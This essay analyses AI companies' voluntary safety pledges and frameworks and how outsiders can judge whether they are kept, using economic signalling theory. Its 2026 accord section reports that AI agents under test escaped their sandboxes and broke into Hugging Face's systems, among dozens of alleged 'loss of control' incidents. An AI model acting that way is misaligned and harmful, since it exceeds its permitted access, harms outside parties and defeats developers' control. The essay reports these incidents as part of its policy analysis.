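# Public safety pledges by AI companies: why firms make them and how to check whether they are kept

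## What AI companies have promised, and what outsiders can see

A safety pledge is a company's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something to reduce the risks of its AI. Most of the debated pledges come from a few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, let outsiders examine them and, in some circumstances, not build them at all. Almost none of these promises were legally binding when the companies made them. Outsiders who want to check whether a company is keeping its promises have to rely largely on what it chooses to publish.

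Pledges come in four kinds. In a joint pledge to a government, several companies endorse one document, as seven did at the White House on 21 July 2023. A safety framework is a single company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Executives also make promises in their own names, in blog posts, interviews and testimony. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced that the company would spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on research into keeping smarter-than-human AI under control. Companies also make promises to their staff. In May 2024, after press reports about the agreements it had asked departing employees to sign, OpenAI told former employees that it would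 not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from clauses that forbade them to criticise the company.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
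3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever steals the weights has the model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. publish a report on the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model;
7. do research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
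8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to make voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists these later additions and scores all sixteen companies on their public record.

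The text covers less than the list suggests. In the July version, commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. Read literally, this meant a company did not have to red-team or report on a new model that was only second-best. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to compare new models with each company's own most advanced model. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and they named no other end date. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the companies' commitments.

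Companies fulfil the sixth commitment mainly through system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. Under the 2023 wording, a report should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Readers can check whether a report exists and covers these topics. But a company may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if it thinks disclosing them would be irresponsible. The commitment also applies only to public releases, so a model used only in-house needs no report, however capable it is.

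### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Ten months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These added a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds. Sixteen organisations signed, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included all seven of the first White House signatories, as well as Cohere and IBM from the second round. The newcomers were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

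Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies were to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds. Such promises are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will put a stated safeguard in place or stop.

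METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the relevant passages of OpenAI's framework. Under that framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then does not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The threshold is fairly definite, and an expert could design a test for it, but OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient. Other companies' wording is looser. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses its thresholds, and xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

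METR found twelve published frameworks in December 2025. None came from six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Anthropic, one of the eight, has since withdrawn its pledge to pause.

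How firmly a pledge binds a company also depends on its escape clauses, which let the company set a promise aside under stated conditions. For example, a company may reserve the right to drop a safeguard once a competitor releases a comparable model without it. In the Seoul text, the most important escape clause concerns disclosure. Signatories owe the public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself what is disproportionate. It should still share what it withholds from the public with "trusted actors", such as its home government. A separate provision lets companies change their approach as the science changes, so long as they publish the change and their reasons. That is sensible in a young field, but it also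 leaves each company free to move the thresholds in its framework.

### The White House Accord of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI acknowledged the break-in on 21 July (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models soon afterwards. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), by early August such news had made the companies' rival blueprints for AI policy, previously thought exercises, the subject of an urgent fight in Washington.

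The next joint pledge came out of that fight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI). Five of the executives run their companies: Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth, Greg Brockman, is OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft.

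The document is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of its wording, which commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
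- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer, an outside check on the company's own safeguards, is new. In 2023 the companies had promised to draw on outside experts for red-teaming, and in Seoul they had promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The auditor now checks "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made much the same complaint to the BBC, saying that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (quoted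 in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). None of the four layers contains a capability threshold or a promise to hold a model back, so on that point the signatories of 2026 promised less than those of 2024.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text also has no standard for an auditor's qualifications or independence, no testing method, no requirement to publish the results and no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not binding in any other way. The analysis finds some merit in the arrangement, because banks and public companies have long run their controls this way, and an auditor whom the company picks and pays can still do a serious review.

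Some early evidence suggests that the accord has had an effect. OpenAI has since announced agreements that give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models, code and monitoring systems, and it cited its commitments under the accord. It is hard to know how much credit the accord deserves, though. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had just sued OpenAI over its safety record, so the company had enough reason to grant access without the accord.

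### Who can see what

A pledge has several audiences, and each sees a different part of the company.

| Audience | Can usually observe | Cannot usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | How a released model behaves in their own use; its system card; their contract | Test results that the company left out; how the model behaved before the company added safeguards |
| Staff | Their own team's tests, deadlines and internal messages | Other teams' work; what executives and directors decide in private |
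| Investors | Accounts, stated business risks, what executives tell them | Whether safety teams get the people and computing power that executives promised |
| Regulators | What the law obliges a company to report, and what the company volunteers | Incidents that fall outside the legal definition; raw test data, unless they have the power to demand it |
| Rivals | Released models, published research, what companies share in industry forums | Unreleased models and the safeguards around them |
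| The public | Frameworks, system cards, press reports | Nearly everything else |

Regulators have a limited view of AI companies' safety problems. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running in July. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under that law. Reporting an incident to the state also does not make it public. Federal officials have a separate, voluntary framework with the large developers for testing models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes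 how smaller companies are unhappy with its secrecy.

A company knows how its models did in tests, how it divides its computing power and how well it guards its weights. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but not on an unreleased one or on the version that existed before the company added its safeguards. They could not check the promise that Sutskever and Leike made in 2023, even though it included a number, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured or how much of it the safety researchers received. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep the details of their security private, since publishing them would help someone trying to steal the weights.

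For this reason, an empty public record is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the sixth commitment, the companies never promised the White House that they would publish evidence of what they did, so they allow that a company may be keeping a commitment without showing it. They also think most companies could disclose somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Silence about accidents is just as ambiguous. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that models had escaped their test environments, KQED warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. A wave of similar admissions followed. When California sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", far more than the public had heard of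 in the summer.

Even the company's own information is incomplete. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

How well outsiders can check a pledge depends largely on what the company promised. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report. Outsiders can usually see whether it has hired an auditor, though they may not see the auditor's findings. A promise not to develop a dangerous model has the most at stake and is the hardest to check, because a company releases nothing whether it halts a project at its threshold, never reaches the threshold, or passes it and continues in-house.

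## Work out what the company gains by promising

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model gives up some freedom, at least on paper, and usually does so voluntarily. A reader who knows what the company expects in return can guess which parts of the promise it will keep and which it may neglect. The likely gains are business from cautious customers, easier hiring of safety-minded staff, calmer investors, friendlier regulation, rivals who accept the same limits, and some constraint on the company's own later decisions. Most pledges serve several of these purposes.

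Companies seldom publish their motives, but Anthropic has come close. When it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it described what it had hoped to achieve with the first version and how far it had succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). It had wanted to force itself to work faster on safeguards, start a "race to the top" among developers, influence the law, and build agreement about when AI had become dangerous. Anthropic wrote this account of itself two and a half years after the first version and did not mention any commercial motives. But it admitted to failures, which makes the account more useful than most.

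### Customers, staff and investors

A bank or hospital that buys access to a model will share the consequences if the model misbehaves, and it cannot inspect the developer. A published safety framework gives the buyer's purchasing department a document to cite in support of the purchase. It is far less clear that publishing one wins a developer much business. The nearest parallel is green products. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine Regulation, the economist Thomas Lyon asked why firms volunteer to pollute less. He concluded that green consumers played a modest part and that firms profited mainly by influencing regulation.

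One of Lyon's examples suggests that customers do matter when a seal helps them identify the products they want. Organic food producers campaigned for years for a federal standard, and their trade association expected fast growth for products that carried the government's new seal. Shoppers cannot see how a farmer grew a carrot, so they need someone to vouch for it. AI safety frameworks have no comparable seal. Each developer describes its safeguards in its own terms, so a customer who wanted to reward the most careful developer would struggle to identify it. Safeguards even make the product worse for some customers, because a filter against dangerous biology questions will sometimes block a harmless one.

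Recruiting staff is probably a stronger motive. People who can build frontier models have a choice of employers, and some of them think the technology could kill a great many people. A pledge gives them a reason to join and something to tell friends who disapprove. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its computing power for safety research makes most sense as a way to recruit such people, because few customers would care about it but safety researchers can do little without computing power.

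The gain comes with a risk. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning sustainability pioneer in cosmetics, found that the company's high aspirations raised its employees' moral expectations. When practice fell short, employees could come to see the company as hypocritical. One cosmetics firm is limited evidence about AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to them. Employees who joined because of a promise are the most likely to notice and mind when the company breaks it.

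Investors have mixed interests in safety pledges. Testing models and guarding their weights lowers the chance of an accident, a lawsuit or a hasty law, any of which could cost investors money. But a company that stops development while its rivals continue may never catch up. Investors would therefore like to hear that the company is careful and that being careful will never require it to stop. This is an inference from what investors stand to lose, and direct evidence of what they ask for would be better. It suggests that some of the wording in safety frameworks is vague because companies want to convince researchers that they would halt development while reassuring investors that they won't have to.

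### Heading off a law

The theory of why firms voluntarily restrain themselves is most developed for cases where they want to avoid regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model a public that can campaign for a law to reduce pollution. A campaign takes time and money, so people will start one only if the law would benefit them enough to justify it. If firms reduce pollution a little before a campaign starts, a law would add less, and people have less reason to campaign for one.

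In a simplified model, let B be the value of a strict law to the public, v the value of what firms already do voluntarily, and K the cost of campaigning for the law. The public campaigns if B − v is greater than K, so the least firms can do to prevent a law is v = B − K.

Suppose the law is worth 10 and the campaign costs 4. If firms do nothing, the public gains 6 by campaigning, and it campaigns. If firms volunteer restraint worth 6, a law would add only 4 and would cost 4 to get, so it is no longer worth fighting for. The firms get away with 6 instead of 10, and they also avoid the expense of opposing the law. If campaigning becomes easier and costs only 2, they have to volunteer 8. If it costs 10 or more, they need not volunteer anything. (The full model also includes the lobbying contest that would decide how strict the law turned out to be.)

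The public does not lose in this example, since getting 6 for nothing is as good as getting 10 at a cost of 4. The firms keep their opponents out of politics by making them better off, whereas a firm normally keeps a competitor out of its market by making the market less attractive. Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how serious the threat of regulation was. They found that firms released less where membership rose.

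The American chemical industry is Lyon's main case. After a leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association found that Americans trusted chemical firms about as much as tobacco and nuclear power. It responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to join and that committed them to continuous improvement on health, safety and the environment. A past president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

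The model fits AI less well because it assumes that firms really do restrain themselves and that the public can tell by how much. Much of the restraint in a safety pledge is promised for the future and would happen inside the company, where outsiders may not see it. If people think the companies have volunteered 6 when the true figure is 2, they will not campaign, and they end up worse off than if they had. Lyon argues that citizens can always return to politics when an industry does too little. That is reasonable for pollution that people can measure every year, but less convincing for a harm that might come suddenly from a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

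Pledges that a government arranges need a separate explanation. Lyon observed that official voluntary programmes in the United States tend to appear when the government cannot pass anything stronger. President Clinton's administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, dropped them by June in the face of opposition, and offered subsidies and voluntary programmes later that year. Lyon worried that firms that expect a friendly programme after a bill fails have more reason to fight the bill. The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026 look rather like such programmes, since both administrations collected signatures where they had no statute. It is hard to say whether either pledge prevented a law, because nobody can observe what Congress would have passed otherwise.

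### Asking for a law

Some companies want regulation, and volunteering can help them get it. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. By the 1970s its patents had expired and its margins on CFCs were thin. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999 and sped up its research into substitutes. Two years later governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out. DuPont gained more than any other company because it led in substitutes.

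Lyon explains that DuPont's offer was so persuasive because regulators could not see what it would cost to do without CFCs. The offer worked as a signal, an action from which others infer something they cannot observe. If one company could do without CFCs voluntarily, the others could presumably do so if required. The same claim from a lobbyist would have been less persuasive.

An AI developer that has already paid for safeguards has a similar reason to want a law that requires them of all developers. Anthropic says it hoped policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation, and it believes it succeeded. It cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis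 for the research group GovAI, likewise describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

The pledges have influenced legislation, but mostly in ways that required little change from the leading companies. Legislators took up the practice of writing and publishing a framework, which those companies had already adopted. They were slower to take up the idea that a developer must stop at a given threshold. Anthropic concedes that federal policy has made little progress on safety and has moved toward competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund conclude from this that if Anthropic believes no company can be safe enough alone, it should push harder for strong regulation.

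### Drawing in rivals

Restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, while everyone benefits from a safer industry. A company may therefore publish a pledge partly to encourage rivals to copy it, so that nobody falls behind. If customers, staff and officials also start to compare pledges, companies may compete to have the better one, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic, which matches METR's total of twelve with Anthropic included. Some companies also built filters against biological weapons like Anthropic's. It is uncertain how much of this was imitation, because several of the companies had promised a framework in Seoul and may have been responding to governments more than to Anthropic. The number of frameworks also doesn't show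 how strict they are.

Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would persuade others to act. Once a model could help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add its own safeguards and present the evidence to governments and competitors. This mostly failed because the evidence was never clear enough. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial involving real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

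A company in that position can justify precautions to itself but cannot easily persuade a competitor to adopt them. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for withdrawing its pledge to pause. It now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at comparable cost. This keeps some of the pressure to raise standards. But Williams and Freund fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will cite its retreat as they weaken their own.

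### Binding the company itself

Managers can foresee that they will be tempted to skip a test when a model is nearly ready and a competitor has just released one. A public promise made before that pressure arises gives the safety team something to cite when it argues for running the test. This works even if the company could break the promise, as long as doing so would be embarrassing.

Anthropic calls its public safety policy a forcing function, meaning that the commitment pushes the company to do the work it promised. In one good example, the policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for models with certain capabilities in chemistry and biology. To meet that standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It switched on the safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Such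 work needs cooperation from engineers, from staff who deal with customers, and from partners who sell the model on other platforms, most of whom have other priorities. A published requirement settles whether the work has to be done. Anthropic's claim that the policy spurred the work is plausible, though nobody can check what the company would have built without it.

Executives in other industries describe the same effect. Lisa Koep interviewed people who work on corporate social responsibility in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one of them called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's summary of the research. Koep found that public statements trigger action inside a company and make it accountable to people outside. Koep's interviewees do this work for a living, so they can be expected to think well of it.

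Binding promises can also backfire. A company that has promised expensive safeguards, or a halt, once a model crosses a threshold has a reason not to find that the model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report this as part of the case for Anthropic's 2026 policy revision. The new policy relies more on a public roadmap of non-binding goals, and the company grades its own progress on them. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had already achieved two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Starting projects and writing a report is little evidence of whether the company would keep a non-binding goal that conflicted with a product launch.

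### One text for several audiences

The researcher, the investor and the official all read the same framework but want different things from it. The usual solution is to use vagueness deliberately to reach one's goals, which the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg called strategic ambiguity in 1984. He argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging communication in organisations, because people in them have several, often conflicting, goals. Strategic ambiguity lets people with different views support the same statement, which he called "unified diversity". It also makes change easier and helps those already in a strong position to stay there.

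Amazon's phrase "appropriate safeguards" allows different readings. A safety researcher can take it to mean whatever the danger requires, and a sales manager whatever is practical. Both can endorse it, and the company can later say that either reading was correct. But vagueness can also be honest. In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it did not know what models several generations away would need. A reader can distinguish the two cases only by watching whether the company adds the missing details as it learns. Anthropic never clearly defined its Level 4 safeguards before the 2026 revision removed them.

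A company's formal arrangements may also come to differ from its daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. To avoid trouble, organisations then decouple the structures from what people do, and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection.

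A safety committee or framework can easily become decoupled from the company's actual work, especially once every respectable developer has one. This can happen without anyone lying. The policy team may write a sincere document that the engineers, who have their own deadlines, hardly read. A useful check is to ask who in the company has to work differently because of the pledge.

### Aspiration or safety-washing

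Critics call a pledge safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company uses it to look more careful than it is. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen's *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), takes a more generous view, arguing that a gap between a company's words and deeds is not necessarily bad. Aspirational talk is their term for a company's description of itself that its current practice cannot yet live up to. Announcing the ideal can help bring it about, because employees start to work toward it and outsiders start to demand it.

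The safety frameworks of 2023 fit this description quite well. They set out safeguards that nobody had yet built, for use on future models, and Anthropic did later put its classifiers into practice.

Nils Brunsson, an organisation theorist, takes the opposing view that talk often replaces action. In his example, a company that sets up a council for gender equality reassures everyone that it is dealing with the matter, and so it can put off doing anything. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen et al., 2020) accepts that this happens. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms have all supported an end to child slavery, while child labour still keeps West African cocoa cheap. But the paper argues that Brunsson looks at too short a period. It cites research on Shell, whose idealised talk about sustainable development drew it into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to change some of its practices.

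These cases illustrate both views but can't show which is right, because none compares a company that made a promise with a similar one that did not. Christensen and colleagues say that aspirational talk improves practice when people inside and outside the company take the words seriously and keep demanding that it act on them. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" attracted mockery, but it also gave campaigners a phrase to use against the company.

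The condition is hard to meet for AI, because outsiders cannot press for action they cannot observe. Aspirational talk is therefore most likely to improve practices outsiders can already check, such as publishing system cards.

### What people heard about the frontier

Companies also benefit from assurances that they never quite put in writing. For years, many people who follow AI safety believed Anthropic had promised not to make the most advanced AI even more advanced. This answered the obvious objection that safety researchers who founded a new AI company would only speed up the race. Ruben Bloom, a critic of Anthropic, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company was committed to this. Some people decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly on that understanding.

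Anthropic's models have since become some of the most capable in the world. Defenders of the company say it never promised they wouldn't. Oliver Habryka, another critic, thinks it did give people that assurance, but he accepts that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. A middle position is that Anthropic's official statements never strictly implied the promise, but the company gave a strong impression of one and profited from it.

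*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), also by Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, helps explain how such a dispute arises. Audiences may take a vague statement for a promise even if it expresses no explicit obligation. It is often hard to tell whether a sentence like "We shall be sustainable" is a promise, a report, an intention or a forecast. Listeners can likewise take "We don't want to push the frontier" as a rule against ever releasing the best model or as a general wish not to hurry.

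The available evidence does not establish that Anthropic broke a promise, because there is no agreed wording to judge it against. It is still fair to ask why the company let the belief stand. A company cannot police every conversation its employees have, but it can publish a correction once it knows that people are basing career decisions on a misunderstanding. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about the pause pledge. Many people thought it was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Anyone who hears such an assurance should write down who gave it, when and in what words, and ask the company to confirm it in writing.

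### Questions to ask about motive

A selfish reason for making a promise does not make the promise false. DuPont expected to profit from the end of CFCs, and the ozone layer benefited all the same. A company that gains by keeping its word may even be more dependable than one that relies on good intentions, which can leave with the people who had them. Motives also mix: an executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and be glad that saying so attracts good engineers. Motive is most useful for predicting how long a pledge will last, and which parts of it the company will let slide first. These questions help:

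- Who was the pledge for? A promise in a recruitment post, in testimony to legislators or in a sales contract has a different audience each time, and the company will care most about the part that audience can check.
- What was happening when the company made it? A pending bill, a summit or a recent accident suggests that the company wanted to calm someone. The White House accord, for example, followed the summer's break-ins.
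- Was the company already doing what it promised? If so, the pledge costs it little now, although it may still make it harder to stop later.
- Does the company support laws that would hold it to the promise? The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions, testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation. A company that volunteers a safeguard and lobbies against requiring it probably wants to keep the option of dropping it.
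- Do different audiences believe incompatible things about the pledge, and has the company tried to correct any of them?
- What would end the gain? A pledge meant to head off a law loses its purpose when the law is no longer likely, and one meant to bring rivals along loses it when they refuse.

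## Judge how much the promise reveals about the company

Careless AI companies gain from safety pledges in much the same ways as careful ones, meaning those willing to give up money or speed to make their AI less dangerous. Both are therefore likely to make pledges, and a particular pledge is evidence that a company is careful only if a careless company would have been less likely to make it.

Economists and scholars of international relations have studied this problem for half a century, though with job applicants and nuclear powers rather than AI developers. They mainly advise asking how much an insincere person or group would have lost by taking the same action.

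### When a signal separates the careful from the careless

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see how long the applicant studied. Spence assumed for the sake of argument that studying teaches nothing useful. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one 1, and a year of study takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in wages for the able worker and 1 for the less able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of study and 1 to everyone else. The able applicant studies for a year and a half because the effort is equivalent to 0.75 and the wage rises by 1. For the less able applicant, the effort is equivalent to 1.5, which exceeds the raise, so that applicant does not study. Employers are therefore right to treat the diploma as a sign of ability,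 even though studying made nobody more able.

The same arithmetic works for an AI company. Suppose, for illustration, that a reputation for care is worth 100. Letting outside evaluators examine each model before release costs a careful company 60 and a careless one 140, because the careless one has more faults to repair or explain. The careful company invites the evaluators because it gains 40 overall, while the careless company does not because it would lose 40. Economists call this outcome separation, since outsiders can tell the two companies apart by what they do. Separation requires the reputation to be worth more than the signal costs the careful company and less than it costs the careless one.

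Small changes in these conditions can stop the invitation from distinguishing the two companies. If the evaluators are lenient and the careless company can satisfy them for 80, both companies invite them and the invitation reveals nothing. If the examination takes so long that even the careful company loses 110, neither company invites them. A careless company may also gain more from a good reputation, because it has more to fear from close regulatory scrutiny. If that reputation is worth 150 to the careless company, it will pay the 140 and invite the evaluators too.

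An expensive act can therefore reveal very little. Even a careless company will pay a great deal to guard its model's weights, because they are its most valuable asset and could be stolen. Outsiders can rarely measure these costs, but they can ask why an act would cost a careless company more than a careful one, and be suspicious if they can't think of a reason.

### What cheap talk can still convey

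Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning. It can't distinguish between companies in the way Spence described, because any company can make the same statement. But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests are close enough to the speaker's.

Imagine a regulator who has to decide how much freedom to give a company. The safety of the company's new model lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows where. The regulator wants to grant freedom equal to the model's safety. The company wants 0.1 more than that. (It does not want unlimited freedom, because an accident would hurt it too.)

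The regulator cannot trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. A rough statement works better. Suppose the regulator takes "needs care" to mean a value below 0.3 and "safe" to mean a value above 0.3, and grants the middle of the range in each case, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.2 would like 0.3. It admits that the model needs care because it prefers 0.15 to 0.65, which is far more freedom than it wants.

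The company admits less as its interests diverge from the regulator's. If it wants 0.2 more freedom than the regulator would choose, it admits a problem only when the model's safety is below 0.1. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the regulator can learn nothing from the company's statements.

Readers can believe some parts of a pledge more readily than others, even when all of them are only words. Companies and the public both want to keep weights away from thieves, so a company is probably telling the truth when it tells its government which attacks it fears. Their interests diverge most over whether to stop a profitable launch. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model "in the extreme" covers that decision, so on its own it reveals almost nothing about which signatories would stop.

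### Four ways to pay for credibility

A pledge is stronger evidence of a company's intentions if the company will suffer for breaking it. The political scientist James Fearon set out this idea in 1997 for states that want their threats of war to be believed. A state can sink costs, which means spending money now that it can't recover whatever happens, or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer later if it backs down. For example, a leader who makes a threat in public will look weak at home if nothing follows.

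*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. A sender can incur a cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender keeps its word. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender recovers some of them by following through. Bomb shelters, for example, are wasted money for a government that never meant to fight, but one that goes to war would have needed them anyway.

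CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on keeping the promise? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
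| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A public commitment to test models binds a company only if somebody will notice that the tests did not happen and penalize the company for it. If nobody outside can see the tests, a company can make the commitment, however solemnly, without intending to keep it. Readers of a pledge should therefore try to identify who would punish a breach and how they would learn of it.

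CSET's example of installment costs is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Each month of waiting cost Anthropic sales it could not recover, but outsiders had little more than the company's word that Claude was ready to sell. CSET also warns in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that companies may see the costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. A company can delay a launch for reasons unrelated to safety, and observers can still take the delay as a sign that it cares about safety.

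Quek also tested how ordinary people respond to such signals. In experiments, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more believable. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made the threat more believable.

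The experiments used imaginary wars, which are far removed from AI, and measured what people believed, which may differ from what they ought to believe. Still, they suggest that companies will get little credit for small gestures. An earlier experiment by Quek found that people can also overlook an informative signal. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents gave way no more often when they did.

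### How far to change your mind

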